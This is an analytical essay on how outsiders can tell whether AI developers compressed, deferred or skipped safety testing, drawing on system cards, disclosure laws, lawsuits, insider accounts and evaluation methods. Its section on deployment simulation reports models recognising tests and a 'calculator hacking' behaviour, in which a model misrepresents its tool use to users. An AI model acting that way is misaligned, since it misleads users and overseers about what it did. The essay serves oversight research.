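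Independent data give this some support. On Epoch AI's general capability index, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 155 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 156. But a general index can miss a jump in one dangerous skill, so the extra hacking tests were worth running.

Google regularly relies on one model's tests in another model's card. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the tests of Gemini 3 Pro, and the June version of the *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* relied on those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. By 26 August, Google DeepMind (2026) had added tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash to the audio card and extended it to more audio models. A reader may need two or three documents, as well as the version of the card available at launch, to find when and how Google tested one of these smaller models for severe risks.

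### "Preview" and "experimental" releases

Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, giving as its reason that the model was "experimental". In April the company called it a "preview" and published a short card, but put off the detailed technical report until the model became generally available. General availability came on 17 June 2025, 84 days after the first public release.

Whether the card was late therefore depends on which stage is labelled the release. The card came out 22 days after the first public release but 62 days before general availability, so an estimate should give both release dates.

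The danger from a model depends on who can use it and what they can do with it, whatever the company calls the release. If thousands of people can use an experimental model, they need its safety results as much as they would after a formal launch. This is true even though the model may change before the final version and a detailed report could soon be out of date. Waiting would also let the report include faults that early users find and staff have missed. A preview for only a few testers is different, because the company can choose them and watch them closely.

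A company can still publish a card on time for a model with this label. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 but published a full card for it.

### Page counts

In mid-2026, people posted comparisons of system card lengths, listing 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. These figures may not be comparable, because the Gemini figure probably refers to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks and is separate from that model's card. Anthropic includes the equivalent tests in its system card.

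A system card's length has little to do with how long testing took. The Opus 4.6 card has more than 200 pages, but about 30 of them cover general abilities such as coding and financial analysis, and an appendix includes a blocklist for one benchmark. The British institute's three working days of testing fill less than two pages. The American centre's biology testing took longer, a week, but gets only one short paragraph.

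Counting only the relevant pages is better than counting all of them, because a longer document can contain less about safety testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) did this for several companies. As of July 2025, Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17 pages, including eight on severe risks and half a page on outside evaluations. Another company's technical report had 22 pages and nothing on safety evaluations.

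Google's card had only six pages when it first appeared. Readers can't tell from the page count whether the growth reflects new tests or a fuller account of old ones. Formatting also affects the count, since the institute measured one web-based card by printing it from a browser, and AI tools can now write long documents quickly. A long card is therefore weak evidence of long testing, but a very short card for a new flagship model is a reason to look for a companion report or ask what is missing.

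### What disclosure laws make public

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has made some of these voluntary practices mandatory. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, a category the law defines by the computing power used in training. A system card can serve as the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

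Under the law, making a model available for others to use counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. With such a rule, Google would have had difficulty defending a three-week delay in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's system card by calling the public release experimental. Even the three-day delay for Gemini 3.5 Flash could have been a violation, if the model is covered and Google had not published the required information elsewhere.

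SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose when testing began, how long it lasted or which checkpoint each tester had. A company can comply by summarising an evaluator's role without giving any dates. It can also redact trade secrets and security details, though it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

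New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet applied to any launch. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. It will create an office to oversee large developers, which will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws should make it easier to tell whether a company published its safety results on time, but not how long the tests took.

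The European Union asks developers for more detail but makes less of it public. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice, which also suggests 20 business days for most evaluations. Those that sign its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report describing their risk assessments, tests and safeguards. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, but in some cases the code allows up to 15 more business days if the developer sends an interim report first. Companies have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the regulator may have a test's dates while journalists and researchers have to estimate them from the system card.

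## Staffing, insider accounts and court records

People who worked on a launch can describe things that dates and system cards don't record, such as whether testers had enough time, whether anyone asked for more, who refused the request, and which planned tests the team dropped. These accounts are less reliable than dates because memory, loyalty and anger affect them, and because most reach the public through a reporter.

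An insider's account is stronger evidence if the speaker ran or watched the tests than if they heard about them from a colleague. Named speakers risk their reputations on what they say. When speakers are anonymous, readers have to rely on the reporter's checking, though staff who could lose their jobs have good reason to stay anonymous. Several sources strengthen a story only if they learned the facts independently.

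A dismissed employee, a litigant, a rival and a company about to sell shares all have something to gain, which should lower confidence in their opinions more than in details that someone else could check. The company's answer is often the most useful part of a story, because the company may concede the facts even if it disputes the criticism.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) appeared on 11 April, five days before OpenAI released o3. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributes the story to eight people familiar with the matter. They said OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate models, compared with six months for GPT-4, though the six-month figure is uncertain.

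The sources also had more specific complaints. OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, which require custom data, extra training of the model and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also worked on checkpoints that OpenAI then developed further, which a former technical employee called bad practice. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that a current tester called the shorter schedule "reckless".

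Another source said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing, a detail Windows Central repeats. If that is right, a test lasting a few days could have missed them. But by 2025, better tools might have found the same capabilities much sooner.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In The Decoder's account, OpenAI explained why less time could be enough but didn't deny that testers had less.

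Eight sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and at least one of them was testing models at the time. But "familiar with the matter" can describe anyone from a lead tester to someone who had read the schedule, and the eight may not all have made the same complaint. City AM names one critic, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, but the remarks it quotes are about secrecy and haste across the industry, not the tests of o3.

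All four of these later articles retell the same report, so they add no evidence. They also change it slightly. Investing.com describes the time OpenAI had recently given testers, while City AM describes the time it "will spend". The Decoder reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while Windows Central reports "up to six months". It is therefore safer to quote the newspaper's own wording.

### GPT-4o: ten weeks or one?

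Outside red teamers had access to GPT-4o for about 64 to 73 days before its launch on 13 May 2024, according to the dates in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had squeezed its safety evaluations into a single week.

Both accounts can be true because they describe different tests. The red teamers were more than 100 outsiders who together spoke 45 languages, and OpenAI asked them to focus on risks from the model's new ability to talk. The week was for tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which then covered hacking, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

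According to the card, OpenAI ran Preparedness tests throughout training, followed by "a final sweep before model launch". The week the Post reported was probably that sweep, though neither source confirms it. The Post also reports that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The week therefore can't have been the only Preparedness testing, and it would be wrong to say that GPT-4o had one week of safety testing in total. Citing the ten weeks of red teaming as the time OpenAI spent testing for catastrophic risks would be just as misleading.

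The evidence that the tests took one week is very good. Three anonymous people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. A representative of the preparedness team confirmed that the tests took one week and acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed", but maintained that this was long enough to complete them. His team had held practice runs, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

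OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners but promised more time for testing in future. Both sides therefore agree on how long the testing lasted but not on whether that was enough.

The most quoted detail is that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the anonymous sources said. The invitation shows OpenAI expected to launch on time, but it reveals little about the quality of the tests. Staff also expected the model to pass, and the fallback plan meant OpenAI would probably have launched some version of GPT-4o anyway.

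The Preparedness tests on the launch version were compressed, since the team's representative said afterwards that the team didn't want to work that way again. METR and Apollo Research did their assessments only after the May launch, so those were deferred. Much of the red teaming that continued after the launch was not deferred, because it tested a feature that OpenAI was still holding back. In its last phase, testers used the voice mode in a phone app, while the version released in May produced only text.

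### What the lawsuits allege

Several families who blame ChatGPT for a relative's death have sued OpenAI, and their complaints make more specific claims about GPT-4o's launch date. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new model on 14 May. It also alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

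So far this is only an allegation. If a court found it to be true, that would establish that OpenAI changed its plan and took time from its testers, which outsiders can't establish from release dates. In the original filing, the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), the parents claim personal knowledge only of their own acts and experiences. They plead everything else "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it without having witnessed it. The amended version gives no source for the claim that Altman moved the date.

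This source bases its claim about one week of testing on "reports", and its quotations match the Post's story, so it doesn't independently confirm the claim. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed "months of planned safety evaluation", but the Post doesn't say how long testing was planned to take. It attributes the phrase "vaunted new preparedness protocol" to employees, though the words were the reporters' own.

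The allegation has come to sound more certain as people have repeated it. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, wrote in a press release that the lawsuits "show" that OpenAI purposefully compressed months of testing into a week. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) drops the words "according to reports". Florida made the same allegation in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

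None of these filings is a court finding. Twelve of the private cases are now consolidated in San Francisco (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August, Florida was still waiting for a ruling on which court should hear its case. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October.

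OpenAI (2025) argues that the Raines' original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. According to Asianet Newsable, the family's lawyer said the company's court response did not address the claim that the launch was rushed. The lawyer is describing an opponent's filing, and it would be unwise to treat silence on one point as an admission.

Squeezing the tests into a week may also matter less to these cases than the plaintiffs suggest. The Preparedness tests didn't cover suicide, so a month of them would have revealed little about how GPT-4o treats a suicidal teenager. In a more relevant passage of their amended complaint, the Raines cite OpenAI's later figures, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm category when testers sent single prompts, but 73.5% in longer conversations.

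This criticism is about what OpenAI tested, not how long it spent testing. The complaint goes too far when it suggests that OpenAI tested the model's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts. The GPT-4o system card describes red teamers holding longer conversations from the second phase onwards, though mainly to examine the voice features.

Sworn testimony is better evidence than a complaint, because a witness who lies risks prosecution. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video in May 2026 in Elon Musk's suit against the company. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Murati said Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. When asked, she said he had not been telling the truth.

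Murati now runs another AI company, which gives her a possible motive. But Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she also recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, so she wasn't simply helping his side. Her testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman told her, but as reported, it doesn't establish that OpenAI released the model without a review.

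Musk's lawyer claimed that OpenAI skipped a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Piedmont Exedra reports that he put the claim to an expert witness, who gave an opinion on what would follow if it were true but had no role in deciding whether it was. OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company skipped the review.

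### Departures, dissolved teams and vacancies

Outsiders can easily count departures but often can't tell why people left. The Raines allege that GPT-4o's launch "triggered an immediate exodus" of safety researchers. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a long-term safety team called Superalignment, did resign within days. According to the Post, however, Sutskever had been absent from OpenAI since Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023. Leike complained about the company's priorities and the computing power available for his research.

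The complaint also quotes William Saunders, a former research engineer, on "rushed and not very solid" safety work. He left in February 2024, before the final tests of GPT-4o, so he can't have been describing them from experience.

Two months after the launch, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning. The company told CNBC that he would still work on safety, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Nobody quoted in the article connects the move with the squeezed week, though the timing might suggest a link.

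A team's dissolution is somewhat better evidence if the team ran release tests. OpenAI broke up Superalignment in 2024, and The Next Web lists two later dissolutions, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. The preparedness team is more relevant to the length of testing than any of these, because it ran the tests that OpenAI compressed into a week for GPT-4o.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July. The Next Web repeated the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without asking OpenAI for comment, and later admitted that it should have. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

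Part of the disagreement may be over the word "disbanded", since The Next Web notes that OpenAI doesn't dispute that it assigned the work to senior staff in existing teams. News coverage introduced another discrepancy, as Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) refers to "staff cuts", while The Next Web reports that nobody appears to have lost a job.

There are reasonable arguments for and against such a change. A central team can see all the risks together, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible. Specialists who work beside the engineers may find problems sooner and have their warnings taken more seriously.

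Events after the reorganisation could support a prediction of either stricter or weaker testing. OpenAI's tests led it to slow work on GPT-6 Astra in August and to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so the company could still stop a model without the old structure. But SecureBio received less time with GPT-6 Astra than OpenAI had agreed to.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a safety post is vacant. Heidecke left in July 2026. When OpenAI named Jain in its reply on 18 August, The Next Web noted that the company had not previously identified the executive in charge of this work. An outsider counting vacancies in early August could have included a post that OpenAI had already filled.

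Job advertisements are similarly ambiguous. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* describes an OpenAI listing for an "insider risk investigator", which was online by mid-January 2024 and later disappeared. Futurism links the listing to the dismissal of two safety researchers over alleged leaks that spring. The listing shows that OpenAI wanted to hire someone for such work, but its removal could mean that the company had filled the job or dropped it.

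A job advertisement for safety testers could mean that a team is growing or that someone has left. Either way, whoever is hired won't contribute much to testing a model due for release next month.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied sharing any company secrets.

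Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, without giving details or putting anything in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

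Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. So it would be inaccurate to say that OpenAI told all three they had lost their jobs for talking to evaluators.

OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a company statement, which said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not publish the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

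The researchers gave their names and described conversations they took part in, so their accounts of what OpenAI told them are fairly strong evidence. Their explanations of the company's motives are weaker evidence. They had just lost their jobs and wrote a joint letter, so their accounts aren't fully independent. OpenAI also has an interest in its own version of events, which outsiders can't check without the investigation's findings.

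Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

The dismissals could limit what outsiders learn about the testing of OpenAI's next model, though they don't show how long the company tested any model. The three researchers warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, a launch with no complaints from staff is weaker evidence of adequate testing than it would have been a year earlier.

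### How much evaluators can do

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside evaluators were getting days with a model instead of weeks. Many also share a single connection to the model with other testers, and it accepts only a limited number of requests.

Suppose an evaluator needs to send a model 60,000 requests and the connection accepts 1,000 an hour. The work takes 60 hours, or two and a half days, if no one else is using the connection. If the evaluator shares it equally with three others, the same work takes ten days. Hiring more staff wouldn't shorten that, so a one-week access window would be too short.

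Money also limits testing, because larger tests use more computing power. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, considered building a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. An evaluator may therefore skip a test it had time to run.

Evaluators have reasons both to complain about short testing periods and to keep quiet about them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out that companies provide access voluntarily and that evaluators have to "stay on their good side". Evaluators who depend heavily on a company may therefore say less about its deadlines.

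METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 partly because it lacked staff, so a missing evaluation isn't always the company's fault. The days just before a launch may also matter less than they used to. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, and some evaluators want to start work at those stages.

### Estimating person-days

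An outsider who knows the size of a team and the length of its testing window can estimate the effort in person-days:

person-days = number of testers × working days × share of each day spent testing

The GPT-4o card lists four phases of red teaming, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 red teamers. These add up to 170 places, though some people may have taken part in more than one phase. The card doesn't date the phases. If each lasted four weeks, or 20 working days, the programme would fit roughly between early March and late June.

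Full-time work would then come to 170 × 20 = 3,400 person-days. But red teamers often have other jobs, and at one day a week the total would be 680.

By launch day, about ten of the 16 weeks had passed. On the same assumptions, the first two phases were complete and the third was half finished:

(10 × 20) + (30 × 20) + (65 × 10) = 1,450 person-days

At one day a week, that is 290. About 63% of the time had passed, but only 43% of the work was done, because the later teams were larger. Judging by the ten weeks before launch would therefore overstate how much of the red teaming OpenAI had finished by then.

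The shortened week of Preparedness tests may have involved more work than its length suggests. The preparedness representative said that booking human evaluators had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If OpenAI spent $200,000, all of it on evaluators paid $1,000 a day, it got 200 person-days of work, or 40 people for five days. The daily rate is a guess, and some of the money may have gone on other costs. Still, that week could have involved roughly as much human work as the ten weeks of part-time red teaming.

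Headcount and person-hours become weak measures once a company automates its tests, because a team that has lost half its staff may still run more tests than before. Computing power and access to the model then limit the work more than the number of testers does.

Person-days remain a useful measure of work that still needs people, such as trials with biology experts or careful reading of a model's answers. For these tasks, the number of specialists and the days each worked are more informative than the size of the whole safety team.

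## Telling a fast evaluation from a skipped one

A small safety team on a tight deadline might skip a test, or it might run every test quickly with good tools. Outsiders can't tell which from headcounts and launch dates. They have to examine each test separately, because a company can fully test a model's hacking ability but never test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Five questions about one test

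1. Was the test due? It was if the developer's own policy, a public commitment or a law required it. Use the version of the rule in force on launch day.
2. Is there a result for this model? A score or a specific finding counts, but a general assurance that the company tested the model doesn't.
3. Does the result describe the released checkpoint or an earlier one?
4. Is it dated before the first release to outsiders?
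5. Did anyone outside the company run the test or see the results?

The first four answers are usually enough to tell what happened. The fifth affects how much to trust them, because a company could misread its results or report them selectively if no one else has seen them.

| What the evidence shows | Label | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|
| A result for the released checkpoint, dated before launch | Completed | Testers' account that they had too little time: compressed |
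| The same, but testers had less time than they thought necessary or than before | Compressed | Proof that they dropped a required part: skipped, for that part |
| Only a result from an earlier model or checkpoint | Carried over | A new result from before launch: completed. A rule requiring a new test, and proof that nobody ran one: skipped |
| A result for this model, dated after launch | Deferred | A record of an earlier run: completed |
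| A rule required the test, and a credible source establishes that nobody ran it | Skipped | A dated result, or an exemption in the rule |
| A rule required the test, but there is no result and no account of what happened | Unknown | A dated result: completed. An admission or a witness: skipped |
| No rule required the test, and nobody ran it | Permitted omission | A rule that did require it: skipped |

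Many cases will start and remain unknown. GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 both launched without a system card, but that didn't establish that OpenAI or xAI had skipped a test. Calling a test skipped requires positive evidence, such as an admission, a witness or a court record. Deferring a test can still break a rule, because a company that promised a result before launch breaks that promise if it produces the result a week later.

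People often overlook which checkpoint was tested, though this can change the result a great deal. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview about a month after the model's launch. The newer checkpoint completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Anyone who relied on the earlier checkpoint's results would have concluded that the model could not complete the second attack.

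### Tests that the rules let a developer omit

A developer hasn't skipped a test if a rule allowed leaving it out. The most detailed rule of this kind is in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues. Developers that follow the code must normally have independent outsiders evaluate a model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed.

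To use this exemption, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also know of no other change, for example in the model's tools or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

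The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a model could be exempt for biological weapons but not for hacking. The developer also has to run the benchmarks, so a company that ran no new tests can't claim the exemption.

Small increases could add up if a developer uses each update as the reference for the next. After eight updates, each scoring one point higher than the last, the newest model would score eight points above the last one that outsiders evaluated. The code requires a safety margin for measurement error, but it doesn't appear to forbid such a chain, so an outsider should ask which model served as the reference. If that model later turns out not to be safe enough to serve as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

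The code also excuses a developer that looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

In both cases the developer has to justify the omission in its report to the EU's AI Office. But it doesn't have to publish even a summary of that report for a "similarly safe or safer" model, so the public may be unable to tell a permitted omission from a skipped test. It's worth asking the company which exemption it used, since it could answer without revealing anything sensitive.

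An update sold under an old name may still need testing. If a developer trains a model further or gives it new tools, and the change materially undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, the code requires a full assessment before the changed version goes on sale. The developer can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still apply.

Company policies also specify what triggers retesting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, covers small updates only if the model's capabilities rise unexpectedly. The company decides whether that has happened, so an outsider who alleges a skipped test has to quote the trigger and show that the model met it. Companies revise these policies, so a critic who quotes an outdated version may accuse a company of breaking a rule it no longer has.

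Agreements with governments can also commit developers to testing. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give American and British government testers their models before deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. If such an agreement covers only some models, a missing government test may not break it. Microsoft's agreement with the British testers is largely about joint research, according to ITPro.

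### Why a short test can be thorough

Automated tests can run in parallel, so a company with enough computing power can do a lot of testing in a few days. OpenAI said it had spent "weeks" hardening GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards with human red teamers and over 700,000 hours of automated testing, according to India Gazette's *OpenAI names ex-Uber India head Prabhjeet Singh as India MD*. Those are hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, so the testing would take one chip about 80 years, but 2,000 chips about 15 days. The figure measures only the amount of computing, which a company could use on poor tests.

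Testing during training can also shorten the last round. If staff have tested each checkpoint for months, they may need only a few days to confirm that the final one behaves the same way.

OpenAI's newest method addresses a different weakness. Safety tests tend to use unusual prompts, and models often recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces the method, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

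OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations between users and an older model and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. Automated auditors search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, while AI graders count the known kinds. OpenAI uses the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after launch, and can check the forecasts later by running the same graders on real conversations.

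Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. For comparison, they used one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

The older test covers only forbidden content. When a kind of forbidden content became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 after launch, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, and the older test 54%. Across all the tracked behaviours that changed by that much, including deception and other misaligned actions, the simulation was right 84% of the time. OpenAI puts the median error in the forecast rates at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or just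 under 7.

The new model was also unlikely to recognise the simulation as a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests when asked to tell tests from real use, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

The researchers had preregistered a prediction that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no more accurate on average, partly because many of the rates barely changed. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by the 1.5 factor, it was closer on 8.

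The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and their audit would have caught it before that model's release, though they established this only afterwards.

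Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, so the trial was fair. But the forecasts used a method that the team changed after GPT-5.4 had launched, so they wouldn't count as pre-release results for that model under the fourth question above.

The method can't replace a search for rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing a single case:

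1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

The sample also left out business customers, users of OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files. In a separate experiment on coding agents, the researchers used a second AI model to imitate the files and websites that an agent would encounter. When the second model had enough information about the original session, an AI judge could hardly tell the simulated sessions from the real ones.

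Outsiders can run a rougher version themselves. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outsider who did this could check whether the misbehaviour rates OpenAI published were plausible, but wouldn't learn whether OpenAI had tested the model.

### What still takes time

Once the simulation exists, OpenAI can test more conversations by adding computing power, with little extra work for its staff. Critics of short testing can reply that much of the work in an evaluation happens before and after the tests run. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires enough time to design or adapt an evaluation, debug it, run it and analyse the results. It also requires enough computing power for repeat runs and enough engineering support to find software faults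 that make a model look less capable than it is.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer of Heron, used to need 20 working days for a set of tests. Running the tests took 12 days, and designing new ones, studying odd results and checking fixes took the other eight. If new tools run the tests ten times faster, the 12 days become 1.2 and the total falls to 9.2, just under half the original time. Running the tests even faster could not bring the total below eight days.

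AI can take over part of that work too, as Opus 4.6 did at Anthropic, but someone still has to check its judgement.

OpenAI's simulation is a fast test that required slow work. The researchers went through eight rounds of improvements to make its imitation of coding sessions convincing, and they needed a separate analysis to find the cause of the large errors. If an audit turns up a new kind of misbehaviour, staff have to write and validate a grader before they can count it.

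A three-day testing window is weak evidence that testing was cut short if the developer ran an established automated suite on a model similar to its last one. It is much stronger evidence if the test was new or the first results were strange. An outsider could ask how many flagged results someone read and whether staff repeated the tests that failed.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft reportedly gave users in India an early version of GPT-4 before its joint safety board with OpenAI had approved it. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes this Deployment Safety Board, which follows procedures the two companies established in 2021. The board reviews sufficiently capable models before they are first released or used in another product. Microsoft also wrote that GPT-4 had gone through this process, but did not say when.

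In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times, in a story reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had begun quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that his complaint was about what "some employees believed", which was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. It also notes that Microsoft denied this.

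Despite the earlier denial, Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker. The article places the confirmation after the investigation appeared, a date worth checking against Microsoft's own statement. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the trial, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that Altman didn't tell OpenAI's board about the missing approval.

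Microsoft's confirmation is the strongest evidence here because it contradicted the company's earlier denial. But according to Madhyamam Online, Microsoft confirmed only that the trial used GPT-4. The claim that nobody had approved the trial comes from the press investigation and former insiders, and these sources may well have been repeating one another.

A statement Microsoft made to Semafor in 2023 could also cause confusion. The company said it had started testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models", but that doesn't show which model it was using there two years later.

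The Indian trial required a review if the board's 2022 rules covered limited trials and matched Microsoft's description of them a year later. If so, and if the reports are right, Microsoft skipped the review for that trial. If the board later reviewed the same version, "deferred" would be more accurate. A dated record of the board's decision would settle the question.

Even then, the companies would have skipped an approval, but not necessarily the tests. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, so some testing may have been under way when the Indian trial began. Nobody has published the dates of that testing or the trial.

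The case also weakens the common view that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before anyone could use it. Fortune (2023) reported in mid-March that Bing had already been using GPT-4 for five weeks. The first acknowledged public use was therefore on about 8 February, 161 to 191 days after recruitment began. If users in India had the model in 2022, the period before its first release was even shorter.

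### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. The UK AI Security Institute had no access before release, a first for an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro was relaying a Financial Times report, which found that similar American organisations did get access.

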